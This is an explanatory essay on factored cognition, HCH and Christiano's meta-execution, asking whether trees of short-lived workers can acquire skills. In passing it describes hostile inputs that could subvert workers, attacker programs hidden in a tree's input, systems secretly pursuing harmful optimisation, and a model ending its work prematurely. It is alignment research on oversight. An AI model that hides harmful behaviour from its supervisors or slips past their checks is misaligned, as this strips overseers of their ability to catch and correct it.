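# Can a Tree of Short-Lived Workers Learn a Skill by Running the Learning Procedure Explicitly?

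## Short-lived workers and the problem of learning

Factored cognition is the idea that many small, mostly independent pieces of work can together replace long, sophisticated thinking. Each worker, either a person or a call to a language model, reads a short text, works on it for a few minutes, writes an answer and remembers nothing afterwards. AI safety researchers took up the idea in the late 2010s because they wanted to supervise AI systems on tasks that no single person could check, and the research organisation Ought built a project around it.

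Learning is hard to divide among short-lived workers because later hours of study build on what the same student retained from earlier ones. The Foreign Service Institute (FSI), which teaches languages to US diplomats, puts French at 30 weeks of classes, in a group of languages that take 600 to 750 class hours to reach professional working proficiency. Ought's imagined workers have fifteen minutes each, so 750 hours would fill 3,000 of their shifts. But 3,000 people who had each studied French for fifteen minutes would not together have the ability of one French speaker. For the group to acquire French, its workers have to carry out the learning as an explicit procedure and leave the results where later workers can find them. In this process, called emulated learning, the workers carry out the steps without any of them learning the language.

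### One worker, a chain, a tree

Ought's *Factored Cognition* starts with a thought experiment in which someone has fifteen minutes and a computer to answer a question. They can look up facts and weigh a few considerations, but if they have never heard of supersymmetry, they won't have time to learn enough physics to say what a field theory looks like in which it is spontaneously broken. The person then gets 100 assistants, all copies of themselves, who each have fifteen minutes of subjective time but run so fast that their answers come back immediately. Ought calls this a one-step amplification. If each assistant also gets 100 assistants, the second level has 10,000 people, each of whom still thinks for at most fifteen minutes.

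Ought's *Scalable mechanisms for solving cognitive tasks* treats this as an algorithm design problem. A worker, H, is a helpful person with a computer science degree who receives a string of text at a terminal, types a string back within fifteen minutes and leaves, "never to return". Ought assumes that all workers are well motivated and know the same things. H then behaves like a mathematical function from strings to strings and keeps no state between calls. An algorithm f takes a task x and a number n, makes at most n calls to H, and returns a solution. Ought wants an f whose solutions keep improving as n grows.

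The candidates appear in Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. A single call,

f(x, n) = H(x),

solves only what one person can solve in fifteen minutes. A chain hands the same task to one worker after another, together with the notes so far. With three workers it looks like this:

f(x, 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init")))

The formula reads from the inside out. The worker in the innermost brackets goes first and sees the task, the number of calls still to come (two) and a blank note. Their output goes to the second worker, when one call is still to come, and the last worker's output is the answer. A chain can keep thinking for as long as there are workers, provided each can read the notes and add to them in the time allowed.

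A decomposition tree lets a worker put subquestions to other workers, who may do the same, up to a shared limit of n calls:

f(x, n) = H(x, H_limit(n))

The top-level worker, asked for 351 × 5019, might send out 300 × 5019 and 50 × 5019, get back 1,505,700 and 250,950, and then send out the final addition as well. Each subquestion comes with part of the budget, and whatever the helpers use is deducted from the worker's own allowance. Waiting is a problem when the workers are real people, because someone who waits for a long subcalculation gets extra time to think. Ought prefers to have one person work up to the first subquestion and another take over when the answer arrives. The second person doesn't know what the first was thinking, so anything worth keeping has to go into the notes.

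Without a bound on n, the tree becomes HCH, which stands for "humans consulting HCH". Alex Zhu's *Paul’s research agenda FAQ* (2018), a guide to the proposals of the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, explains HCH with a man called Hugh, who owns a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. He is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who consults another copy, and so on without end. Nobody can build this machine, but it sets an upper limit on what finite trees of Hughs might do. Zhu also describes a strong version, in which the copies can talk to one another directly and read and write a shared memory.

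### Getting a training signal

Even a finite tree is slow and uses a lot of resources. Christiano's remedy is to train a fast model to give the answers the slow tree would give (distillation), then have many copies of that model work together as a stronger system (amplification), and repeat the two steps.

Dividing a task among a tree of workers is meant to produce a training signal, a measure of how well a learning system is doing. A program can score a game of Go and a person can label a photograph, but some tasks are too large for anyone to judge unaided. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the example of managing every detail of a large computer network's security. A person could still split that job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and ways the two might interact, and at the bottom of the tree a person could judge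 whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. Combining these small judgements gives a training signal for the large task.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes the loop in detail and tests it. An expert, H, takes a question and picks a useful subquestion, which the model in training, X, answers. After a fixed number of these exchanges, H composes a final answer. A second model learns from the transcripts to imitate H's choices, then takes H's place to produce many questions with answers, and X trains on these. At first X answers at random, which doesn't help H. X then learns the simple answers that H can give alone, H uses these to answer slightly harder questions, and X learns those answers too. Each round of training splits a question at most one level deep, and any further depth comes from what X learned in earlier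 rounds.

The test used five toy problems, including finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 nodes and 128 links. X learned them almost as quickly as a model trained directly on correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. Amplification needed tens of thousands of example decompositions, while direct training needed tens of millions of examples. That difference matters a great deal if an expert has to supply the decompositions. But in these experiments H was a hand-written program that could split every question correctly. Christiano and colleagues say the experiments don't show whether people can decompose interesting real tasks.

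Short tasks also suit data collection. The only concrete way Ought knew to train a model on deliberation was to record people taking explicit actions in narrow contexts and have the model imitate them. In a later tutorial, Ought added that explicit steps let a supervisor check the reasoning as well as the final result.

### Keeping the inputs small

The stricter requirement that a worker read very little comes from a worry about security, not from anything above. William Saunders notes in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018) that readers of Christiano easily miss it. In Christiano's proposals, the worker's job is done by an overseer, the person whose judgement supplies the training signal. Saunders distinguishes two kinds of overseer.

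A high-bandwidth overseer has between fifteen minutes and a day. They take a request in ordinary language, read as much of it as they have time for, and read their helpers' answers. A low-bandwidth overseer may read only inputs from a fixed, finite set, whether those inputs are the original request or answers to subquestions. They pass along anything else unread, using a label (a pointer) that stands for it. Meta-execution is Christiano's scheme for running whole computations this way.

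Christiano guessed that a set of 10⁸ possible inputs would probably be safe and 10³⁰ probably would not. By Saunders's conversion, a worker limited to 10⁸ inputs could see about 10 words of typical English at a time, or one short sentence, while 10³⁰ inputs would allow about 38 words. For a coarse greyscale image, the same range is about 6 to 24 pixels.

The limit guards against text that turns a cooperative person into a saboteur, which might be a misleading philosophical argument or a blackmail threat. A tree with enough workers and enough text may well run into such a text, and the first worker affected can spread it to others through their answers. Nobody can check how a person would react to every possible page, but checking a hundred million short inputs is at least conceivable.

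Saunders points out that one could therefore record the low-bandwidth overseer's response to every permitted input and replace the overseer with the resulting lookup table. Any reason to doubt that many copies of the table could do a task is also a reason to doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could do it. This severely limits learning. A high-bandwidth worker can learn for a quarter of an hour by reading a page on French verbs, trying it on a paragraph and writing down what went wrong, but the rows of a table never change. The table also leaves out whatever people know only when they see the whole of something, such as a translator's feel for a sentence.

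Saunders treats the experiments Ought was planning as tests of high-bandwidth oversight, in which workers read freely. If those workers fail at a task, workers who see only ten words at a time will fail too. Success would not show that the more restricted workers can do the task unless each fifteen-minute job is also shown to break down into ten-word jobs.

Engineers who build AI agents work under a cruder limit, one not designed for safety. A language model can take in only so much text at once. Osmani observes in *Long-running Agents* that even a window of a million tokens (the word fragments that models read) fills up, that performance drops well before it is full, and that each new session starts blank. An Anthropic article on software for long coding jobs describes what was effectively a chain of short-lived workers. The software cleared the context and started a new agent with a written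 handoff from the last one. The engineers needed these resets because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as its context filled. With Claude Opus 4.5 the tendency largely went away, and they dropped the resets. Such limits change with each generation of models, but the limits Christiano proposed would remain however capable the worker became, because they are there to allow supervision.

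### Where learning could be stored

When a system learns something, it changes, and the change has to be stored somewhere. A person stores it in the brain, but a worker here can't keep it in its own memory, because the worker leaves after fifteen minutes or the model call ends. That leaves three other places to store it.

One is written state, meaning text or data that later workers can read, such as the notes in Ought's chain or the shared memory of strong HCH. Zhu's FAQ discusses how the HCH of a person who knows no calculus could work out how to build a rocket. Zhu answers that the knowledge would accumulate in the shared memory, while the people acted as workers for a larger system, much like ants in a colony. Zhu admits to being still somewhat confused about the details, which are the difficult part. A note helps only if a worker new to it can find it, read it and apply it within one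 shift, which most people could not do with a calculus textbook.

Another is the structure of the tree, meaning which subquestions workers ask, in what order, and who receives which answers. A tree that consistently splits multiplications into hundreds and tens has a method, even if no worker could describe it. In plain HCH the structure is lost once the answer arrives, so an improvement lasts only if something preserves it. Ought suggests caching, which means saving each response of H and reusing it whenever the same situation recurs. Two saved workspaces are enough to find the length of a list. In one, the worker finds that the list is not empty, asks for the length of the remainder and adds 1. In the other, the list is empty and the worker replies 0. The two responses work for any list of any length because the workers never looked at the items.

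The last place to store a skill is the weights of a distilled model, the adjustable numbers in which ordinary training stores what a neural network learns. Weights can hold skills that nobody knows how to write down, and they are fast to use, but they are hard to read. Christiano and colleagues note that training discards the decomposition and that the model will generally reach its answers differently from the tree. They count this as an advantage, since solving the pieces of a problem separately is often much less efficient than treating it as a whole, but it also means that a supervisor can no longer follow the steps.

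Recent work on self-improving AI agents classifies what can change in a similar way. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) divides it into the model, its context (prompts and memory), its tools and its architecture, and *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) lists model, memory, tools and workflow. Tools are programs that an agent writes and keeps, so they belong with written state. Architecture and workflow correspond to the structure of the tree.

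### Using a skill and acquiring one

No worker in the multiplication example learns a new skill. Every worker can already do arithmetic, and the tree only organises what they know. Even organising existing knowledge can be hard. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes an experiment in which delegating subtasks helped with factual questions and reading comprehension but failed completely at detecting deception. The subquestions drew out what a conversation was about, but the question of whether the assistant in it was behaving suspiciously was lost during delegation.

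Acquiring a skill is a different problem from using one. A tree whose workers speak French only has to divide a French text among them. If none of them speaks it, the tree has to learn French from outside sources, such as a grammar or a stack of translated documents, and its workers have to extract the rules, store them, find the right one for each sentence and correct it when it proves wrong. Saunders asks whether someone could solve a problem from a mathematics textbook in fifteen minutes by delegating to people who do not understand the material and who each have fifteen minutes with the book. The distinction is easy to miss with language models, because a model that speaks French learned it in training, from far more text than any student reads. Translating French well shows that a tree of such models can use a skill, but to show that it can acquire one, the tree would have to learn a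 skill missing from the models' weights.

Distillation can also blur the distinction. In the toy experiments, X ended up with a fast method that nobody had demonstrated to it. But H already contained everything needed to define a correct answer. Following H's decompositions all the way down would have produced the right answers with exponentially more computation, so what X gained was speed.

Zhu argues that enough patience can make up for missing knowledge. Suppose that a person with an IQ of 180 who knows only arithmetic could prove Fermat's last theorem in 2,000 years, and that people with IQs of 160, 140 and 120 each need a century to make the progress that someone 20 points higher makes in a year. Then someone with an IQ of 120 could prove it in 2,000 × 100³, or two billion, years. These ratios are guesses, and the argument works only if they hold even for ideas that the slower thinker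 may never be able to grasp. It also assumes a single memory that lasts two billion years. A tree would have to replace that memory with notes, and whether notes can do so is in dispute.

Theoretical work has mostly not addressed learning. Work on debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, established that with enough rounds the judge can certify answers to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that learning should be at the centre of research on supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Ought had already recognised that if short tasks could be composed to solve any problem to any standard, a tree could do every task that now takes people years of study without any worker learning anything. Ought thought it reasonable to expect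 that short tasks cannot be composed to do this, but pursued the approach anyway because the attempt might turn up methods that work well in practice before they reach their limits.

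## Meta-execution: a computer built from short-lived workers

Workers that rely on notes instead of memory need a way to use notes far longer than they have time to read. Christiano's meta-execution is a scheme for doing this. It combines annotated functional programming with strong HCH. Annotated functional programming, which he described in 2016, lets workers handle large objects through short messages. Strong HCH lets a worker ask the same helper further questions. Meta-execution also adds a level of indirection, in which the workers work out what an agent should do when faced with the user's question, rather than answering it directly. Christiano hoped the result would be both more capable than a single worker and harder to subvert with malicious text. In *My recent posts*, a roundup of his writing, he called it his leading contender for both purposes and said it was "totally unclear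 how well it can work".

### Messages and pointers

The basic object is a message, made of text and pointers to other messages. Ought puts square brackets around the parts to hide. If one worker asks "What is [300] * [5019]?", the next worker sees "What is #1 * #2?" They can open #2 and find 5019, or they can use a pointer in their own question without opening it, such as by asking whether #1 equals 1.

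A message of a few words can therefore stand for an object of any size. No worker could receive a list of a million elements and sort it, but a worker can receive the message "first element #1, remaining elements #2", where #2 opens to another message of the same form. A book can be one sentence and a pointer to the rest. A French grammar would work better as a branching structure, with a top message that points to verbs, nouns and so on. A worker who needs the past tense of *venir* would open only three or four messages, provided the wording led them to the right ones. Some software for language models now works in much the same way. It keeps a long prompt outside the model, and the model opens passages and calls copies of itself to deal with them.

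Christiano took the name from functional programming, a style of writing software in which a procedure takes in values and returns a new value without altering anything else. In meta-execution, ordinary language accompanies the values, and a worker takes the place of the procedure. The worker receives a message, opens some of its pointers, sends out subquestions and writes a reply.

### Returning to the same helper

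In plain HCH, a helper is no longer available after answering. Strong HCH keeps the helper available by allowing pointers to agents as well as to text. Ought labels the successive versions of an agent @1, @2 and @3. A worker asks @1, which is new, for the size of a football field. The answer, 4,351 square metres for American football, comes with a pointer to @2, which is the same agent after this exchange. The worker can then ask @2 "What about a soccer field?", which would not make sense to @1 without the earlier question. The answer, 7,140 square metres, comes with a pointer to @3. All three versions remain available, so the worker can return to @2 and ask about something else without the soccer question in the conversation.

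Messages can contain pointers to agents, so one worker can give another an agent to consult for judgements. In one of Christiano's examples, a worker has to find the smallest element of a list according to [blue], an agent that can compare two things. The worker unpacks the list into its first element, [green], and the rest, [purple]. They can ask another worker for the smallest element of [purple] according to [blue], and get back [red]. Without needing to know what kind of things are in the list, they then ask [blue] to compare [green] with [red] and reply with the smaller.

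Unlike a software agent, a person can't be copied and restarted later, so when the workers are people, Ought again has a new person handle each message, using the written record of the earlier exchanges. The agent @2 is then just that record. Strong HCH gives the tree a convenient way to keep memory in writing, but after a thousand exchanges the record is too long for anyone to read in one shift, and most of it has to go behind pointers too.

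### Why nothing changes in place

No worker can edit a message or an agent. Someone who asks for [purple] in sorted order gets a pointer, [black], to a new list, while [purple] still points to the unsorted list. A new version of a message can share most of the old version's parts. Suppose 4,096 French vocabulary entries sit at the bottom of a tree in which each message above them has two pointers. Replacing one entry takes 13 new messages, one for the entry and one for each of the 12 levels above it. The new messages point to the old ones for everything else.

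Christiano adopts the rule because programs that change stored data in place each have their own conventions about who may change what, and when. Workers who arrive with no memory would have to know those conventions already. If one worker rewrote a rule about French adjectives while another was relying on it, the second worker's results could be wrong with no sign of the cause. When nothing changes in place, workers need only one convention, which Ought states as "Return what is most helpful to the agent that instantiated you."

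As a result, an improved grammar helps only the workers who receive a pointer to it. A worker in another branch who has already received the old pointer will keep using the old rule, and no one else can correct it.

### Deciding what an agent should do

In the scheme as described so far, the worker at the top of the tree receives the user's question. Liam Donovan, in an online discussion of meta-execution, took this to be what remains without the indirection: the tree starts from the specific question that someone wants answered. With the indirection, it starts from a question about an agent:

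What should an agent in state [red] do after receiving input [blue]?

The reply has to supply both the agent's output and its new state. In symbols,

(y, s′) = F(s, x),

where s is the old state, x the input, y the output, s′ the new state and F the whole tree of workers. The system sends out y, keeps s′ and waits for the next input.

Learning can happen in this loop. The state [red] might be a set of notes on French after fifty lessons, and [blue] a sentence that the agent mistranslated, with its correct translation. The new state would be the old notes with an extra rule. F stays the same. The workers know no more French at lesson 51 than at lesson 1, but they have better notes to consult.

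The reply is a message full of pointers, so the software has to extract the actual text from it. It asks for the first character, then for the rest of the string, and repeats this until nothing remains. To get a character, it asks for the character's number in the standard ASCII code, and to get a number it asks whether the number is zero, then whether it is odd or even. If it repeats these questions with half the number each time, the letter Y, whose code is 89, takes fifteen yes-or-no questions. The system can keep the pointer to the new state as it is, because a state is already a message.

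Ought describes the indirection as a tree inside a tree. Where an ordinary tree would give a person a question, meta-execution starts another tree to work out what action to take in context #1. The pointer #1 leads to the original question, which is split into its first word and the remaining words, with each word split into its first letter and the remaining letters. If reading the whole question would have made a person malfunction, working through it in pieces may avoid the harm. Donovan asked whether the messages and strong HCH mainly make the system more capable while the indirection mainly makes it more secure, which fits Ought's description. The indirection also multiplies the work. If the outer tree needs 1,000 decisions and each one takes an inner tree of 1,000 decisions, the task takes a million decisions.

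A learner also needs to interact with the outside world. Any number of workers can look things up in Wikipedia without affecting one another, but a French tutor remembers what people have said, so two workers who both wrote to the tutor would interfere with each other. Ought offers two solutions. In one, the whole tree uses the transcript so far and the agent's state to produce a single message, then runs again from the top when the reply arrives. In the other, workers reach the tutor through a special pointer that they can't copy. A worker who passes the pointer to a helper loses it. Sending a message uses it up, and the reply includes a new one.

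### Finding the length of a list

Suppose that a list holds the words *chat*, *chien* and *oiseau*, and that someone asks for its length. Every worker who receives a question of this kind can follow the same steps:

| What the worker has in front of them | What they do |
|---|---|
| What is the length of list #1? | Ask whether #1 is empty |
| It is empty | Reply 0 |
| It is not empty | Ask for the remainder of #1 |
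| The remainder is #2 | Ask for the length of #2 |
| The length of #2 is #3 | Ask for 1 + #3 |
| The sum is #4 | Reply #4 |

The first worker finds that the list is not empty and asks for the length of the remainder. A second worker gets that question, with a list containing *chien* and *oiseau*. A third gets a list containing only *oiseau*, and a fourth gets the empty list and replies 0. The third worker then replies 1, the second replies 2, and the first replies 3. Ten more workers answer the small questions about emptiness, remainders and sums, each of which takes one look.

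The first three workers did exactly the same things, so with caching, somebody has to make each of the six decisions in the table only once, even for a list of a million words. The sums also need saved responses, but not many. If the tree stores numbers digit by digit, starting from the last digit, adding 1 involves eleven cases, one for each digit and one for running out of digits.

In Ought's account, caching saves work but doesn't change what the tree can do in principle. The workers here already knew how to count, and the cache only stored what they did.

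The less a worker opened before responding, the more often its saved response can be reused. If the worker read *chat* before making a decision, that decision can be reused only for *chat*. "How long is list #1?" and "What is the length of list #1?" have separate entries in the cache, although they mean the same thing. Ought suggests that machine learning could help by recognising equivalent questions and deciding which values to hide behind pointers. Even so, a translator can't leave most of the words closed, so caching should save much less work with French than with lists.

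### Budgets

Nothing in the scheme so far stops a tree from growing forever. In the comments on Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), a reader, Vaniver, points out that if Hugh passes each question on unchanged, there is an endless chain of Hughs, none of whom does any work. Hugh has to answer the questions he can and split the others into easier ones. Christiano agrees that if the chain of questions never ends, the definition of HCH doesn't determine a unique set of answers. Another commenter worries that one of the possible answers might be a text that brainwashes its reader into repeating it as their own answer.

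Meta-execution prevents endless growth by giving the first agent a budget, 10⁹ operations in Christiano's example. Looking at an object or sending a message uses one operation. As in Ought's trees, an agent sends part of its budget with each question, and the recipient returns what it doesn't use. An agent that runs out must reply immediately, but it can reply by asking for more operations and explaining how it used the earlier ones.

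Finding the length of the three-word list takes 23 operations. Each of the three workers with words in their list sends four messages, the worker with the empty list sends one, and the ten helpers each look at one object. For n words the total is 7n + 2, so a budget of 10⁹ is enough for a list of about 143 million words, ignoring the extra work on long numbers. The first worker doesn't know how much of the budget the second will need, but it can safely pass on everything it has left because whatever is unused comes back. But when a task splits into several parts, someone has to guess how hard each part will be before anyone has tried it.

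### Running any program

A tree that can count words might also learn French, because with a large enough budget it can run any program. Ought sketches two arguments for this. In one, the workers act as an interpreter for the programming language Scheme, which their system of messages and replies closely resembles. Textbooks contain a short Scheme interpreter written in Scheme, so the workers would have instructions to follow. The other argument uses a Turing machine.

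A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer. It has a tape divided into cells, a head over one cell, and a finite table of rules. For each combination of internal state and symbol under the head, the table specifies what to write, which way to move, and which state comes next. Turing machines can compute anything that an ordinary program can, and a universal Turing machine can imitate any other from a description on its tape.

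At any moment, four things describe the whole machine: its state q, the symbol a under the head, a list L of the cells to the left and a list R of the cells to the right. Both lists start from the cell next to the head. Write b:L for a list that begins with b and continues with L. If the machine writes c, moves left and enters state q′, then

(q, a, b:L, R) becomes (q′, b, L, c:R).

A worker can carry out this step with L and R still behind their pointers.

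For example, a machine can add 1 to a binary number by starting at the right-hand end in a state called "carry". If it reads a 1, it writes a 0, moves left and stays in that state. If it reads a 0 or a blank, it writes a 1 and stops. When the number is 1011 (eleven), the first worker sees the state, the final 1 and two pointers. They open the left-hand pointer just far enough to find the next digit, another 1. They then compose a message that puts a 0 at the front of the right-hand list, and ask a second worker to continue from there. The second worker does the same. The third sees a 0, changes it to 1 and stops, which leaves 1100 (twelve). No worker sees more than two digits, even for a number with a million digits.

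Evan Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) contains a proof along these lines for strong HCH. Each worker carries out one step and asks a helper for the result of the rest of the run. If the machine has just stopped, the worker reports the result, which is correct. If it has k steps to go, the worker's answer is correct as long as the helper's answer for k − 1 steps is, so by induction the answer at the top is correct. Strong HCH can therefore solve every problem in R, the class of yes-or-no problems that some program is guaranteed to settle in finite time. Both Hubinger and Ought suggest storing the tape as a doubly linked list, with links running in both directions. Two lists that run outward from the head are enough, and they suit a system in which an old message can't gain a link to a newer one.

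Without pointers, the workers would have to copy out the tape at every step, so the tape would have to stay short enough to copy. Hubinger first showed only that this weaker system reaches PSPACE. His follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, raised the result to EXP, the class of problems that a program can solve in a time that grows exponentially with the length of the question. In the new proof, no worker holds the tape. Workers ask for the machine's state and current symbol after i steps, or for the symbol j cells away from the head, and derive each answer from answers about step i − 1. The numbers i and j remain short enough to write down even when the run is extremely long. But the same questions recur throughout the tree. Finding the machine's state after twenty steps takes tens of millions of calls, although there are at most 441 different questions among them. A cache would remove nearly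 all the repetition.

Learning algorithms are programs, so the argument applies to them too. If a computer can learn to translate French by some procedure, a tree of workers who know no French can carry out the same procedure, with the examples, the intermediate results and the finished translator all stored in messages.

### What universality leaves open

The argument does not account for how many operations a computation needs. A budget of 10⁹ operations rules out any computation that needs more, and even that many would take one person about 1,900 years at a minute each. Hubinger's proof also assumes that workers never make mistakes and that training has made the models perfect at their task.

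Commenters on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* disagreed about how much such a result tells us about real systems. P is the class of problems that a program can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. One commenter assumed that no physical machine can solve problems outside P, and concluded that nobody could build the perfectly trained systems in the proofs, so arguments that those systems are safe would not establish that real ones are. Another replied that it is still useful to know what perfect training would lead to, but warned against treating the classes as a literal measure of human ability. People can't multiply a trillion numbers together, even though that problem is in P. Complexity classes describe how the work grows as the input gets longer, and a person with fifteen minutes runs out of time long before the input is large enough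 for that growth to matter.

Universality also gives no reason to use people or language models as the workers. A small universal machine needs only a few dozen rules, so a lookup table could replace every worker in the tree. An ordinary computer would run the same program much faster and more reliably. The benefit for supervision also disappears, because somebody who confirms that "carry, 1" leads to "write 0, move left" learns nothing about whether the whole program is translating a letter or doing something harmful.

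Universality can undermine the security that the indirection was meant to provide. A tree that can run any program may end up running one that an attacker has hidden in its input. Attackers already do something similar to ordinary software by chaining together harmless fragments of its own code. Each worker in the tree would see only a few harmless-looking symbols, so none would be well placed to notice the attack.

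Someone also has to choose the program. Nobody has written down the procedure by which a student learns French, so the workers can't just follow it. Given enough labor, they could train a neural network by hand using the standard method, but they would end up with a mass of numbers that none of them could read. Otherwise they would have to devise a way of learning French themselves, which takes understanding that simulating a Turing machine does not. A theorem about computation can't settle whether people who each have fifteen minutes, or even a day, would understand enough to do this.

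## Learning calculus through a chain of one-day students

Universality shows that short-lived workers could run any program that learns, but not whether they could learn something difficult in any other way. Christiano had asked Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, to name a bottleneck that Christiano's kind of system could never get past. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Yudkowsky argued that the workers probably couldn't learn something difficult without running such a program.

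Yudkowsky answered with a chain of students, all copies of one clever person, who each live for a day. Each student starts out knowing only concrete arithmetic and can understand algebra by the end of the day. He asked how such students could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks, "without just operating a Turing machine that operates an AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a machine with the breadth of human ability). Without that condition the answer would be trivial, because the students could together carry out any computation, including an AGI's.

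The students get only one day because distillation needs many examples of people's work, and nobody could collect enough if each one took a month. The students can read freely during their day.

### A method without an everyday metaphor

The simplest way to train a neural network is to measure each weight's slope, which is how fast the error changes as that weight changes, and move every weight slightly downhill. Better methods also use the Hessian, a table of how each slope changes as each weight changes, but for a network with a million weights this table has a trillion entries. Hessian-free optimisation avoids building the table by measuring how the slopes change along one direction at a time and combining a few of these measurements into a good step.

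Suppose a network has two weights, x and y, and its error is ½(100x² + y²). At x = 1 and y = 1, the slopes are 100 and 1. The error is so steep in x that moving by more than 0.02 times the slope overshoots and makes x worse. With steps that small, y needs more than 200 of them to shrink to a hundredth of its starting value. Measuring the curvature allows better steps. Moving x to 1.01 raises its slope from 100 to 101, a change of 1 over a distance of 0.01, so the curvature is 100. Dividing the slope at x = 1 by the curvature gives a step of 1, which takes x to the bottom. The same calculation for y also gives 1, so a single step in both weights reaches the lowest point. In a real network the weights interact, so combining the measurements takes more care.

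A student who had never heard of calculus could follow this recipe with arithmetic alone. Yudkowsky wanted the students to invent the method and build designs with it, which is much harder. He avoided ideas that have a good everyday metaphor, such as second derivatives, which people can think of as acceleration. He saw no metaphor for Hessian-free optimisation that would let someone who didn't understand calculus mathematically use it in engineering. Even if such a metaphor existed, he thought that person would be very unlikely to come up with it. He admitted that the example was slightly dated because engineers had stopped using the method.

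### If no student understands

Every student starts the day as a fresh copy who knows only arithmetic. Notes from earlier students can teach them algebra, but learning it takes all day, so on these assumptions none of them ever understands calculus. If the chain still produces a working design, its members must be following rules they don't understand. Yudkowsky compares them to an immortal dog trained to operate a Turing machine. The dog can carry out every step of a calculation about curvature, but any understanding of curvature is in the rules. Nobody in the chain knew enough to write those rules, so someone outside it had to.

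He argues that either some student understands calculus, which is impossible in one day, or the students are running a program that came from somewhere else. A commenter on the post suggested that the understanding could come from the designers, who would work out in advance how the workers should act, perhaps in enough detail that a lookup table could replace the workers. That would be a reasonable answer if the workers only had to use a skill, but designers who planned every step to Hessian-free optimisation would have done the learning themselves.

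Low-bandwidth workers, whom a lookup table could replace, are in the dog's position from the start. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* concludes that a system of such workers would not really learn to reason from humans. People would first have to work out how to reason explicitly, and the AI would learn from that.

### The Chinese Room

Yudkowsky's argument borrows from the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person who speaks only English follows written rules for answering Chinese messages with Chinese characters. The answers make sense to Chinese speakers outside, but Searle argues that the person doesn't understand Chinese, so running a program isn't enough for understanding. A well-known reply is that the person is only one part of the room, and that the whole system of person, rules and paper does understand Chinese.

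Yudkowsky accepts that reply, but argues that if the room can understand something that the person inside doesn't, that person has no say in how the room uses it, and is "powerless to express their own taste in restaurant orders". Christiano had once described to him a system of people who live for a single day and pass around the phone numbers of other agents, with nobody understanding the whole system. Yudkowsky called it a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". Good people could run every part of it without their goodness affecting what it did. Letting them occasionally write a symbol other than the one the rules give wouldn't help, because they wouldn't know which symbols led to harm.

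The challenge therefore concerns both performance and understanding. Anyone can check whether the students can produce a good design by training a network and counting the steps, and for this test it doesn't matter whether the room really understands anything. But the students' ability to keep the system safe depends on what they themselves understand, so a chain could pass the performance test without resolving Yudkowsky's worry about safety.

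They may not need to understand everything, though, and the dilemma leaves out this possibility. In the comments, a reader compared the tree to a company, whose executives know few of the details but have a fairly good picture of the whole. A student at the top of a tree might understand that some helpers had found a way to measure curvature with little work, and what the others wanted it for, without being able to derive the method.

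But an outline can miss things. Yudkowsky gives the example of a program for solving a Rubik's Cube. It is easy to test whether the program solves the cube, but that test wouldn't show whether it also manipulates the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals. Students who knew only what a design was for would have the same difficulty.

### Christiano's replies

Christiano, replying between the paragraphs of the same post, called the difficulties legitimate and largely agreed with Yudkowsky's account of them. He had the impression that Yudkowsky thought overcoming them would be about as hard as making AI safe from scratch, and he didn't see why.

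On safety, he thought that systems become harmful because something in them optimises for the wrong thing. He wanted to build weak agents in which this doesn't happen, combine them into a more capable system without introducing any harmful optimisation, and repeat. He said he had never argued that good parts make a good whole, and he agreed that well-meaning workers could still carry out a harmful optimisation, in which case his plan would have achieved nothing.

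To question amplification's ability, Yudkowsky had asked Christiano to imagine a neural network that plays Go better the longer it runs, but only up to a point. If engineers train a second network to produce the result of a long run immediately, and then run that network for longer still, its play won't keep improving, because the system gets no outside feedback on whether its moves are good. Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He didn't consider this a strong objection, because he thought that people, even with little time each, would eventually converge on good enough answers.

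That is the point in dispute, and he gave no argument for it there. Yudkowsky wasn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 who each lived for a day would ever invent fire or the wheel. But Hessian-free optimisation is a more favourable case than Go without a score, because the students could try each proposed method on a tiny network, by hand if necessary, and see whether the error fell faster than before.

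Christiano also suggested running the experiment, though not with Hessian-free optimisation itself, because inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of the time. But he thought his approach could manage things that looked even harder to him. First he wanted to know more precisely what Yudkowsky expected to fail. He attributed their disagreement to different views about how far people can divide thinking into pieces, and hoped to find simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky would predict different results.

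One commenter predicted good demonstrations within a year or two. People with moderate training would break tasks like designing Hessian-free optimisation into tiny pieces, fairly and without acting as "human transistors". The commenter didn't expect anyone to carry out a hard task in full. Ordinary people would stand in for some parts of the tree, and someone would work through a part in small steps only if another person challenged it. When a reader asked about the demonstrations two years later, they had not appeared. The reply was that there had been reasonable progress on some physics questions, which were easier but raised basically the same problems, and that it had been much slower than hoped.

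### Time spent catching up

Let T be the length of a student's day, and L the time a new student needs to learn what the next step requires. That leaves T − L for making progress. With an eight-hour day and seven hours of catching up, each student contributes one hour, so the chain needs eight times as many days as one person who remembers everything. With seven and a half hours of catching up, it needs sixteen times as many. If catching up takes all eight hours, the chain makes no further progress, however many students it has.

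Yudkowsky's assumptions make L equal to T, since algebra takes the whole day. But L needn't stay the same. Earlier students could spend a year improving the algebra lessons, and a later student may need only a small part of algebra. To find the slope of x², for example, a student compares its values at x and x + h:

((x + h)² − x²) / h = 2x + h

As h shrinks towards zero, the slope approaches 2x. Deriving this takes expanding one square and doing one division. The next student can start from "the slope of x² is 2x" without deriving it. Yudkowsky's challenge doesn't rule out getting from there to Hessian-free optimisation in steps of this size. It would only if some step needed more background than anyone could absorb in a day, however good the notes were.

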